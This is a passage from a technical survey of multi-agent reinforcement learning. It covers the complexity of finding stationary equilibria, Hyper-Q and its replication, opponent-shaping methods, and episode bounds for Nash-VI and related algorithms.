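Each learner keeps one number for every state and action, an estimate of its return if all players took that action. After each step, it finds out whether all players took the same action, and it makes an ordinary Q-learning update only if they did. These updates are samples from a single-player decision process in which choosing an action means choosing it for everyone, so the standard convergence proof applies, and all the learners' tables converge to the same limit. If each state has only one best common action,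 all the learners eventually find it.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, two Kant-Q learners learned to always cooperate, earning 3 points each per round. Independent Q-learners and Friend-Q learners defected and earned 1. But always cooperating is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to always defecting would get 5 per round, raising its discounted total from 30 to 50. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to defection and recommend it for settings such as fleets of identical AI agents.

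They also tested it on a simulated fishery, where the remaining stock doubles every month up to a limit of 20 tons per agent. Each of 200 Kant-Q agents caught 10 tons a month and the fishery lasted the full year, while independent Q-learners emptied it in the first month. This result required all the Kant-Q agents to explore with the same random seed. When they explored independently, they almost never chose the same action, so they hardly learned anything.

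The restriction to common deterministic policies also means that if two players earn a point only by choosing different actions, they earn nothing under any policy that Kant-Q can learn.

### How hard is the problem itself?

A better algorithm might still find stationary Nash equilibria of general-sum games, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can always do so quickly. The relevant class of problems, PPAD, is defined by a search task on a directed graph. Every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, either of that path or of a different one. Another end must exist, but the graph may have exponentially many nodes, with only a short program to compute each node's neighbours, so following the path could take far too long.

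PPAD contains the problems that can be translated into this one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one by following such a path. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-hard problems lack fast algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this does not directly contradict the corresponding conjecture for PPAD. Assuming the PPAD conjecture, they show that even crude approximation is hard. When payoffs are between 0 and 1, any strategies have exploitability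 at most 1, yet for every fixed error below 1, there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm always achieves that error.

A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is PPAD-hard too. Xiaotie Deng and co-authors showed that approximating one is also in PPAD, according to *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026). By this measure, adding states makes the problem no harder.

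However, the states alone can make finding an equilibrium hard. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so every stage game is trivial. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard even with two players, γ = 1/2 and a fixed approximation error. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) also proves that turn-based games are hard, but gives a polynomial-time method for some reward structures.

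In their proof, Daskalakis and colleagues construct a game that simulates a circuit. The probability of an action in one state represents a number in the circuit, and small groups of states serve as gates, where the players' incentives force the right relation between these numbers. The NoSDE example contains a simple version of this mechanism, where player 1's incentives in state 1 force player 2's sending probability in state 2 to be 5/12.

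### Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard too

A linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a matrix game, but finding a stationary CCE of a Markov game is PPAD-hard, even when the players take turns. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state, so a shared signal has nothing to coordinate and a stationary CCE gives a stationary Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find. A linear program does not work here because a state's Q-values depend on the policies in the other states, so the equilibrium conditions multiply unknown probabilities together.

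Daskalakis and colleagues proved this hardness result unconditionally for policies that must be approximate equilibria from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting state, their result for a fixed error relies on a conjecture called PCP for PPAD, which states that a certain circuit problem remains PPAD-hard even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the gates. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among the results of an internal model. The proof would make the second result unconditional too.

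Farina and colleagues showed that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-complete even in two-player games where both players affect the rewards but only one affects the transitions. A stationary CCE need not give a Nash equilibrium in these games, so the difficulty is not limited to games where the two coincide. If the players may instead draw one shared random seed at the start and use it throughout, no-regret learning finds a CCE efficiently. But the seed links the players' choices in different states, so those choices no longer depend on the current state alone.

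### Why time-dependent policies are easier

The difficulty disappears for CE and CCE if the policy may depend on the step number. In a game with H steps, backward induction finds a CE or CCE by solving H linear programs per state. Each step's solution depends only on the steps after it, which avoids the circular dependence of a stationary policy.

Backward induction also works for a discounted game that is cut off after a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.99, stopping after about 460 steps loses at most 1% of the largest possible total discounted reward. Backward induction requires the rewards and transitions to be known. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns a time-dependent CCE from play. The number of episodes it uses depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, not on the number of joint actions. V-learning has the same advantage, but its policies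 depend on the history of play.

Computing a Nash equilibrium by backward induction is hard in general, because it requires finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game in every state, which is PPAD-hard even for one state and one step. Turn-based games are the exception. Each stage game only requires picking the best action for the player whose turn it is, so a time-dependent Nash equilibrium is easy to compute, although a stationary one is hard. This difference between time-dependent and stationary equilibria also explains why value iteration could find cyclic equilibria in NoSDE games but not stationary ones.

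### Zero-sum network games

A zero-sum game with more than two players can be as hard to solve as a general-sum game, since any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose payoff is minus the sum of the others'. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) studies an easier special case. The players are nodes of a network, and each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game. Each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these games, and all the players' payoffs sum to zero.

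In a matrix game of this kind, a CCE gives a Nash equilibrium if each player independently uses its own action probabilities from the CCE. Because payoffs come from pairs, what a player would earn from a fixed action depends only on its neighbours' separate probabilities, so making the players independent doesn't change it. By the definition of a CCE, each player's payoff in the CCE is at least what its best fixed action would earn, which is at least what it earns when everyone plays independently. The CCE payoffs and the independent-play payoffs each sum to zero over all players, so all three amounts must be equal for every player. No player can therefore gain by deviating from the independent policies.

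The Markov version also requires the transitions to be a random mixture of transitions that each depend on one player's action, and only players who are neighbours of everyone may affect them. Every stage game then has the network structure, so backward induction can find a CCE in each state and turn it into a Nash equilibrium. This makes time-dependent Nash equilibria tractable.

Stationary equilibria of zero-sum networked games are PPAD-hard to find unless the network is a star, in which every link is between a central player and one of the others. The NoSDE game suggests why they are hard to find even in a triangle, where all three players are linked. We can add a third player to that game, a banker who has no choices and pays the other two their rewards. The three payoffs then sum to zero, and each reward depends on only one player's action, so the game fits a triangle. The banker doesn't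 change the other players' incentives, and the same construction works for any two-player turn-based game. A fast method for finding stationary equilibria on triangles would therefore solve all the turn-based games that Daskalakis and colleagues proved hard. In a star with at least three players, only the central player can affect the transitions. Park and colleagues proved that a simple learning process, in which players respond to each other's past behaviour, converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in these games.

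## What does Hyper-Q learn, and does it reach a Nash equilibrium?

Nash Q-learning predicts the other players' behaviour by solving a stage game. Hyper-Q learning estimates it from the actions they actually take. Tesauro (2003), in *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed it to avoid three assumptions that he found in earlier multi-player versions of Q-learning:

- a learner can see the other players' payoffs;
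- all players use the same learning algorithm;
- throughout training, the others' strategies follow from a game-theoretic analysis of the current Q-values.

Hyper-Q only requires the learner to see the other agents' actions. Its goal is to find the response that yields the most reward against opponents who may keep changing, not to find an equilibrium, so an equilibrium between two Hyper-Q learners would be a by-product.

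### Values for whole strategies

The algorithm keeps a table Q(s, y, x), where x is the learner's mixed strategy and y is its estimate of the opponents' mixed strategies. The learner draws an action from x, receives reward r, sees the next state s′ and forms a new estimate y′. It then changes one entry:

Q(s, y, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, y, x) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, y′, x′)), with the maximum over strategies x′

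The greedy rule picks the x with the highest Q(s, y, x) for the current s and y. Hyper-Q is ordinary Q-learning in which the state includes the opponent's strategy y and an action is a whole mixed strategy x. The table can therefore record how the learner's play changes the opponent's. If favouring rock now makes the opponent play paper more often, the entry for favouring rock can include the later reward from playing scissors.

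Learning values for mixtures only helps against some opponents. If the opponent ignores the learner, or reacts only to the actions it sees, the value of a mixture is the average value of its actions, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture. A mixture can be strictly better if the opponent reacts to the learner's probabilities directly, or if y leaves out something that affects the opponent's behaviour.

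### When the problem has only one player

Tesauro identified three kinds of opponent that turn the learner's problem into a single-player decision process with state (s, y):

- Fixed opponents always use the same strategy in a given state.
- Self-driven opponents change by a fixed rule that depends only on s and y. One example is a large population in which no individual has a noticeable influence.
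- Reactive opponents observe x and change by a fixed rule that depends on s, y and x. This can happen if players announce their mixed strategies.

In each case, s, y and x determine the expected reward and the probabilities of what comes next, as Q-learning's convergence proof requires. However, that proof is for a finite table, and mixed strategies form a continuum. Tesauro used a grid of strategies and did not try to prove convergence, because a grid can lose information that the next step depends on. He conjectured that Hyper-Q would converge against these opponents with a different discretisation method that has been proven to converge for single-player problems. He thought convergence was unlikely against arbitrary opponents.

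The reduction also fails if the estimate y is wrong. Suppose that one opponent has just switched from rock to scissors and another from scissors to rock. A learner that averages past actions may estimate half rock and half scissors for both, even though rock will now beat the first opponent and paper will beat the second. The same table entry then averages the rewards from both situations, weighted by how often each occurs. This is a partially observable problem, which the standard convergence proofs don't cover.

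### Two ways to estimate the opponent's strategy

The simpler estimator is an exponential moving average. After each observed action, the learner updates

y ← (1 − μ) y + μ u

where u has a 1 for that action and 0 for the others. Tesauro set μ = 0.005, so the estimate mostly reflects the last few hundred actions. Even against an opponent who always plays each of three actions with probability 1/3, each estimated probability is typically off by about 0.024. A larger μ would follow changes faster but make the estimate noisier.

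The second estimator applies Bayes' rule to a finite list of candidate strategies. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probabilities that the candidate gives to the observed actions, each raised to a weight. The latest action has weight 1, and the weight falls by μ with each step back in time until it reaches zero. The estimator then divides the results by their total so that they sum to one.

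For example, suppose μ = 0.25 and there are two equally likely candidate strategies, an even mixture and one that plays rock two-thirds of the time. The opponent has played paper, then rock twice.

| Observation | Weight | Even (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Rock-heavy (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, two rounds ago | 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.408 |
| Rock, one round ago | 0.75 | 0.439 | 0.738 |
| Rock, latest round | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
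| **Product** | | 0.084 | 0.201 |
| **Probability after the update** | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the rock-heavy candidate would have probability 0.67. If paper had come last, it would have only 0.54.

The Bayesian version of Hyper-Q uses the whole distribution, updating the entries for every candidate y in proportion to its probability. The greedy rule then picks the x with the highest average value. In *Efficient Bayesian Ultra-Q Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Gauderis, Denoodt and colleagues (2023) noticed that Tesauro's update still contains a single next estimate y′, although the Bayesian version has a distribution instead. In their reimplementation, they averaged the next values over the distribution before taking the maximum.

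### The rock-paper-scissors tests

Tesauro tested Hyper-Q on repeated rock-paper-scissors, which has one state. Each action's probability could take 25 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/24. This gives 325 mixed strategies per player and 325² = 105,625 table entries. He used γ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, and reset the strategies to random values every 1,000 steps.

The plotted runs against the first opponent last about 1.6 million steps. With the moving average, each step changes one table entry, so the average entry receives about 15 updates. At a learning rate of 0.01, an entry updated 15 times keeps 86% of its starting value. Much of the table was therefore probably far from correct, although play may visit the important entries more often.

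The table quickly becomes impractically large in bigger games. In Littman's soccer game, a player has five actions, and the same grid spacing gives 20,475 mixed strategies. Even if y covers only the opponent's strategy in the current state, the table needs about 319 billion entries, compared with 19,000 for minimax-Q. Tesauro acknowledged that the grid scales badly and hoped that other ways of approximating the table would be practical.

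The first opponent used infinitesimal gradient ascent. A player using this method observes the other player's mixed strategy and moves its own a small step in the direction that most increases its immediate expected payoff. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that when both players use it in a two-player, two-action game, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, although their strategies may cycle forever. The theorem doesn't guarantee the gradient player an equilibrium payoff here, because rock-paper-scissors has three actions and Hyper-Q isn't a gradient method.

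Hyper-Q earned a small positive average reward against this opponent, less than 0.04 per round, where a win earns 1. Part of this came just after resets. But in a longer run without resets, Hyper-Q still earned a positive average reward, and it kept the opponent switching erratically between two probabilities of playing rock and two of playing paper. The Bayesian version started with by far the worst rewards, then overtook the moving-average version and nearly matched a version that was given the opponent's exact strategy.

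The second opponent used policy hill climbing, which Bowling and Veloso introduced. It learns one Q-value for each of its own actions, ignoring the other player's strategy, and moves its mixed strategy a small step towards the action with the highest value. Its next change depends on these Q-values, which can't be determined from its current strategy y, so Hyper-Q faces a partially observable problem even when it knows y exactly.

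Hyper-Q's rewards were larger here. According to Gauderis and colleagues, Tesauro's results level off at about 0.17 per round for the Bayesian version and about 0.1 for both the moving average and perfect knowledge. Tesauro could not explain why the Bayesian estimate did better than perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. His experiments don't distinguish between two possible explanations. Recent actions may contain information about the hill climber's hidden Q-values that its current strategy doesn't, or the Bayesian version may learn faster because it updates many entries at once.

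### A replication with different results

Gauderis and colleagues repeated both tests, averaging over 20 runs. Against gradient ascent, every version of Hyper-Q earned between −0.01 and 0.01 per round, and the opponent settled at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Against policy hill climbing, every version lost:

| Version of Hyper-Q | Tesauro's reward per round | Reward per round in the replication |
|---|---|---|
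| Perfect knowledge | about 0.1 | lower than −0.15 |
| Moving average | about 0.1 | about −0.15 |
| Bayesian | about 0.17 | about −0.10 |

The ranking in the last column comes from the paper's results section. The discussion section gives a different ranking, with perfect knowledge best and the moving average worst.

The opponents may have been quite different in the two studies. Tesauro did not report their settings, while Gauderis and colleagues searched for the settings that made each algorithm perform best on average. For gradient ascent, the step size could matter a great deal. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, studied multiplicative weights, a related learning method that gives exponentially more weight to actions with higher past payoffs. In a zero-sum game with m actions for the learner,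 payoffs between −1 and 1, and learning rate η, their bounds imply that nobody can earn more than

ln(m) / η + ηT/2

above the game's value over T rounds. The first term becomes negligible per round in a long game, leaving η/2, or 0.005 when η = 0.01. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, found that long-run profits also grow in proportion to η for a wider family of learners that includes a close relative of gradient ascent. The replication used a gradient step size of 0.01, so a profit near zero is no surprise.

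This does not explain the losses to policy hill climbing. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that knowing the hill climber's current strategy is useless because the strategy changes drastically at every step. That is hard to reconcile with their own settings, in which no probability changes by more than 0.01 per step, about a quarter of the spacing between grid points. Hyper-Q could have broken even by always playing (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is on the grid, so its losses show that it lacks the safety guarantee of minimax-Q.

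### Hyper-Q against itself

When Tesauro trained two Hyper-Q learners against each other, the corrections to their tables became at least as small as against the other opponents. But the strategies cycled among a few grid points instead of settling at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and each player's average reward was close to zero.

Even if Hyper-Q reached the equilibrium, it might not stay there. Against an opponent who plays (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), every strategy earns zero on average in that round, so small errors in the table can determine which one looks best.

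In rock-paper-scissors, the learners can't have found a cyclic Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although Tesauro suggested they might have. At any grid point other than the even mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), some action earns the opponent at least 1/24 on average. An opponent who knows the cycle could play that action once and then play the even mixture forever, which guarantees an average of zero from then on. In an equilibrium, the opponent would have to earn at least as much as this, so the player using the uneven mixture would expect a loss, which that player could avoid by switching to the even mixture. So in every Nash equilibrium of this repeated game, both players use the even mixture in every round that equilibrium play reaches. An average reward of zero doesn't show that the learners reached an equilibrium, because two equally matched players can both be exploitable.

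### Bayesian Ultra-Q and a cooperation game

Gauderis and colleagues also proposed Bayesian Ultra-Q, which updates the entire table at every step. The Bayesian version of Hyper-Q spreads each observation over the opponent's possible strategies. Ultra-Q also spreads it over the learner's own strategies, with more weight on those similar to the one in use. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two strategies, each written as a list of probabilities.

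Updating the values of similar strategies together spreads information quickly but makes the values less accurate. The even mixture and "always rock" have a similarity of 0.58, so a reward earned with the even mixture moves the value of "always rock" more than half as strongly as that of the even mixture. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the update no longer solves the original Q-learning equation. In rock-paper-scissors, Ultra-Q also earned about zero against gradient ascent and lost about 0.20 per round to policy hill climbing.

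It did much better in a game in which both players receive the same random reward. The average rewards are:

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 1 | −40 | −10 |
| **First plays 2** | −40 | −3 | −4 |
| **First plays 3** | −7.9 | −10 | −5 |

The best outcome is for both players to play action 1, but a player who plays it alone can lose 40. Action 3 is the best choice for either player when the other acts at random.

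Pairs of Hyper-Q learners with perfect knowledge of each other's strategies settled on action 3, earning −5. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the first player could get −4 by switching to action 2. The moving-average and Bayesian versions earned about −12 after 600,000 steps, little better than the −13.2 from random play.

Ultra-Q came much closer to the best reward of 1. In the run that Gauderis and colleagues describe, the two learners first settled on action 3. After 300,000 steps, both happened to try action 1 at once, and the large reward quickly changed both tables. Such sensitivity to a large reward could be harmful in a game where a lucky reward is misleading.

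### Later methods that include the opponent's learning

Hyper-Q's main idea, treating the opponent's current policy as part of the state, was later adapted to neural networks. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) cite it as an inspiration in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their learners reuse old experience, which becomes misleading as their teammates' policies change. The teammates' networks have far too many weights to include in the state, so the paper adds two numbers instead, the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration. These indicate how far the teammates' learning had progressed when the experience was collected. The addition greatly improved the performance of networks without memory in small StarCraft battles. Networks with memory gained less, because they could partly infer the stage of training from their observations.

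*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, M-FOS, in which each step is a whole episode of the game. The action is the learner's next policy, and when the game is small, the state contains all players' complete current policies. Unlike Hyper-Q, M-FOS trains a rule for choosing policies directly, without a Q-table. In repeated matching pennies, it earned zero against itself, but it earned 0.20 per round against a simple gradient learner by pushing that learner around a cycle, much as Hyper-Q did.

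In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, M-FOS scored −0.51 against the gradient learner, which scored −2.14. Two M-FOS learners scored about −1 each, but only after a training schedule that started them against gradient learners and gradually replaced those opponents with copies of M-FOS.

*Meta-Value Learning*, by Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), is closer to Q-learning. It estimates the discounted sum of a player's future payoffs as everyone's policies continue to change, and each player adjusts its policy to increase this sum. Cooijmans and colleagues relate their method to independent Q-learning and report that it usually converges in practice, but don't prove that it does.

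There is a proof for a table-based version of M-FOS, which is also close to Hyper-Q. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) place both players' Q-tables on a grid and assume that small changes in these tables have limited effects. Against an opponent who uses ordinary Q-learning, the learned policy is then, with high probability, close to the best response on all but a limited number of steps. The opponent's Q-table contains the information missing from its current strategy, and this missing information was the difficulty with policy hill climbing. However, the limit on the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the game. Even in matching pennies, the full table did not fit in memory, so their experiments used a short history of actions instead.

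A faster general method is unlikely to exist, even for one-state games. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) considers a player who knows both payoff tables and knows that the opponent uses multiplicative weights. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always plan a near-optimal sequence of actions in a general-sum game. The loss compared with the best plan can be a fixed amount per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to many other learners and show that letting the planner use mixed strategies doesn't help. A Hyper-Q learner's task is harder because it must also discover the opponent's learning rule.

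In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) drop the explicit estimate y. They trained neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The networks learned to work out during a game which kind of opponent they were facing, and pairs of them came to cooperate. When the input instead identified the opponent from the start, either as a particular fixed strategy or as another learner, the learners ended up defecting against each other. Their explanation is that a player who must adapt during the game can be influenced by the other player, and that when both try to influence each other, they push each other towards cooperation.

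## How many games must be played to learn a zero-sum equilibrium?

The convergence theorems for minimax-Q and Nash Q-learning assume that the players try every joint action in every state infinitely often, but they don't specify how the players reach those states or how long it takes. Suppose an episode has up to ten steps. At each of the first nine, only one of the first player's ten actions leads to the next step, and the others end the episode with no reward. If that player acts at random, it reaches the tenth step once in a billion episodes on average. Random play still satisfies the theorems' assumption, because it tries everything infinitely often in the long run. But if the only reward is at the tenth step, the player learns nothing useful for about a billion episodes.

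Bai, Jin and Yu point out in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) that earlier researchers who counted the games needed mostly avoided this difficulty by making strong assumptions. Some gave the learner a simulator that could start from any state and joint action. Others assumed that each player could reach every state whatever the other did. The algorithms in this section need neither assumption, because they direct their own exploration.

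### Optimism with one player and with two

A single learner can explore efficiently by overestimating the value of rarely tried actions, as Delayed Nash Q-learning does. Trying such an action either earns a high reward or produces data that lowers the estimate. The algorithms below inflate their estimates by adding a bonus that shrinks with experience. In the ten-step example, the estimate for every untried action starts at the highest possible value. Each episode then either rules out one of the 81 wrong actions or reaches the tenth step, so the player reaches the tenth step within 82 episodes.

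In a zero-sum game, the players are optimistic in opposite directions. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) therefore presents VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds), which keeps an upper bound Q⁺ and a lower bound Q⁻ on the value of every joint action to the first player. The first player should act greedily on Q⁺ and the second on Q⁻, but each player's best action depends on the other's mixed strategy. The algorithm therefore solves for both strategies together, by computing a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in which the first player's payoffs are Q⁺ and the second player's are −Q⁻.

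These payoffs don't sum to zero unless the two bounds are equal. The stage game is therefore general-sum even though the Markov game is zero-sum, and finding a Nash equilibrium of the stage game is PPAD-hard. This problem doesn't arise in turn-based games. For games with simultaneous moves, Bai and Jin also give a polynomial-time algorithm that explores first and plans afterwards, but its bound on the number of episodes is larger by a factor of H.

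### Optimistic Nash value iteration

Liu and colleagues found a way to keep the two bounds, avoid the hard computation and need fewer episodes. Their algorithm is optimistic Nash value iteration, or Nash-VI. The game has S states, A actions for the first player, B for the second and H steps per episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no total exceeds H. At first, every Q⁺ is H and every Q⁻ is 0. Each episode then goes as follows:

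1. For each step, state and joint action, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a, b) as the share of its t earlier visits that led to s′.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes new bounds for every joint action it has tried:

   Q⁺(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, b) V⁺(s′) + β + g, but at most H

   Q⁻(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a, b) V⁻(s′) − β − g, but at least 0

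Here V⁺ and V⁻ are the bounds for the next step, and β and g are bonuses.
3. At each state, it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) π of the stage game with payoffs Q⁺ and −Q⁻. It sets V⁺(s) and V⁻(s) to the averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ under π.
4. If V⁺ − V⁻ at the starting state is smaller than in any earlier episode, it saves π.
5. The players play one episode with π, and the algorithm adds the observed transitions to its counts.

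At the end, each player receives its own marginal policy from the saved π. The first player's policy is μ(a | s) = Σ_b π(a, b | s), and the second player's is ν(b | s) = Σ_a π(a, b | s), where a and b are the first and second players' actions.

During training, the players may have to coordinate their random choices, because π can be correlated. They can use the final policies, which depend only on the state and the step number, without coordinating.

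### Why there are two bonuses

The bonus β depends mainly on how often the players have tried the joint action. In the simpler of two versions, leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

β = H/√t + H²S/t

The first term is the usual error in an average of t samples between 0 and H. It is large enough for estimating the expected value of the next state under the true equilibrium values V\*, which don't depend on the data. But the bounds must also cover what a player could get by a best response to the current policies. Those policies come from the same data as P̂, so the usual error formula doesn't apply to their values. VI-ULCB therefore uses a bonus large enough for every possible set of next-step values at once, which makes the bonus √S times larger and the number of episodes S times larger.

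Liu and colleagues instead split the best-response value into V\* and a remainder. The first term of β covers V\*. The remainder is never larger than the gap D(s′) = V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′), which shrinks as the algorithm learns. The error in the estimated probability of s′ is about √(P̂(s′)/t), and a geometric mean is at most an arithmetic mean, so up to constants

√(P̂(s′)/t) ≤ P̂(s′)/H + H/t

Multiplying by D(s′), which is at most H, and summing over next states gives at most

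(1/H) Σ P̂(s′) D(s′) + H²S/t

The first part is the bonus g, up to a constant, and the second is the remaining term of β.

That last term is small only after many visits. With H = 10, S = 100 and all constants set to 1, it equals 10,000/t, so it is at least 10 for the first thousand visits to a joint action. This keeps Q⁺ at its maximum and Q⁻ at zero.

### Why a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough

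Step 3 takes polynomial time, because it only requires a linear program. Liu and colleagues credit the idea to Xie and co-authors, who used it in 2020. The proof needs only the property that defines a CCE. The first player can't raise its average Q⁺ by committing to a fixed action a\*. As in zero-sum network games, what it would earn from a\* depends only on the second player's marginal ν. So for every a\*,

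V⁺(s) ≥ Σ ν(b | s) Q⁺(s, a\*, b), summing over b

V⁺ is therefore an upper bound on what the first player can earn against ν, even if the second player chooses independently. Likewise, V⁻ is a lower bound on what μ earns against any opponent. The players' possible gains from deviating then sum to at most V⁺ − V⁻. When the two bounds coincide, the stage game is zero-sum and the marginals form an exact Nash equilibrium.

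Suppose the algorithm is learning a version of matching pennies. It has tried tails-tails less often than the other pairs of actions, and has bounded the matcher's values as follows.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

This stage game has only one CCE, in which the players happen to choose independently. The matcher shows heads with probability 1/3 and the opponent does so with probability 7/13, which gives V⁺ = 0.62 and V⁻ = 0.30. The possible gains therefore sum to at most 0.32 for any true values within these ranges. If the true values are 0.8 for a match and 0.2 otherwise, the gains sum to 0.12.

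The players choose tails-tails 31% of the time. They would choose it 25% of the time if its range were 0.7 to 0.9, like that of heads-heads. The matcher treats tails-tails as worth 1.0 and the opponent treats it as a loss of only 0.4, so both favor the entry that needs more data.

### From bonuses to a number of episodes

The proof for the simpler version of β has five steps:

1. With high probability, the errors in all the estimated transition probabilities stay within the range that the bonuses allow for.
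2. Working backwards from the last step, the bonuses keep Q⁺ and Q⁻ valid, and the CCE property keeps V⁺ and V⁻ valid. At the start of the episode, the players' possible gains therefore sum to at most V⁺ − V⁻.
3. The gap at each step is at most about 2β plus (1 + c/H) times the expected gap at the next, where c is a constant and the c/H comes from g. Over H steps these factors multiply to at most eᶜ. So g costs only a constant factor, and the gap at the start is at most a constant times the sum of the β bonuses along the way, apart from noise that averages out.
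4. The main term of β is H/√t at the t-th visit, so N visits to one entry contribute at most 2H√N. There are HSAB entries, and K episodes make KH visits. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2H√(HSAB × KH) = 2H²√(SABK).
5. Dividing by K gives an average gap of about H²√(SAB/K). This falls to ε after about H⁴SAB/ε² episodes. The saved policy has the smallest gap of all, so its gap is no larger than the average.

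The second version of β replaces H/√t with σ/√t, where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the next state's value. This saves a factor of H. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. That variance is spread over H steps, which makes σ² about H on average and not H². The number of episodes becomes

H³SAB/ε²

VI-ULCB requires H⁴S²AB/ε².

### Exploring before the rewards are known

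Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that must explore before seeing any rewards, for example because it will later face several tasks in the same environment. Their algorithm, VI-Zero, sets all rewards to zero and keeps only an upper estimate. Without rewards, this estimate measures only uncertainty, and the players jointly choose the action where it is highest. A planner then adds each task's rewards to the estimated model and solves the resulting game by backward induction.

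For N tasks, VI-Zero needs about H⁴SAB log(N)/ε² episodes in total. Running Nash-VI separately on each task would multiply its episode count by N, so VI-Zero needs far fewer episodes when there are many tasks.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for some family of games, any learner exploring without rewards needs at least on the order of H²SAB/ε² episodes. The learner has to examine every joint action because any of them might matter once the rewards are known. An algorithm whose episode count grows with A + B instead of AB must therefore use rewards to decide which joint actions to try.

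### Optimistic Nash Q-learning

Nash-VI stores an estimated probability for every next state, which takes HS²AB numbers. Bai and colleagues proposed two algorithms that keep no such model. The first, optimistic Nash Q-learning, updates the bounds directly from each observed transition:

Q⁺(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q⁺(s, a, b) + α (r + V⁺(s′) + β)

The update for Q⁻ subtracts β instead. The algorithm then finds a CCE at the state just visited and uses it to update V⁺(s) and V⁻(s). The step size at the t-th visit is (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives recent samples more weight than a plain average would. With H = 10, the hundredth sample gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. This reduces the influence of the crude early values, but it also averages over fewer samples, so β has to be larger, about √(H³/t). The counting argument above then gives H⁵SAB/ε² episodes.

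The proof first shows only that V⁺ and V⁻ approach the game's true value. That doesn't make the current policies hard to exploit, because each Q-value is a weighted average of targets from many episodes, in which the players followed different policies. Bai and colleagues therefore build what they call a certified policy, which mixes the old policies with the same weights. The first player uses it like this:

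1. Pick one of the K training episodes at random.
2. At the current state, draw an action from the policy used in the chosen episode, and observe the opponent's action.
3. List the visits to this state and joint action, at this step, that came before the chosen episode. Pick one at random, using its weight in the Q-value.
4. Switch to the episode of that visit, and repeat from the second instruction at the next step.

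The resulting policy depends on the history of play. To use it, the player must also store the policies from every training episode, which soon takes far more memory than storing the model would have.

### V-learning: no table of joint actions

The other algorithm, Nash V-learning, was the first whose episode count grows with A + B. For each state and step, each player stores one value, plus a score for each of its own actions. With S = 100 and A = B = 10, each player stores 1,100 numbers per step, compared with 10,000 for a table of joint actions.

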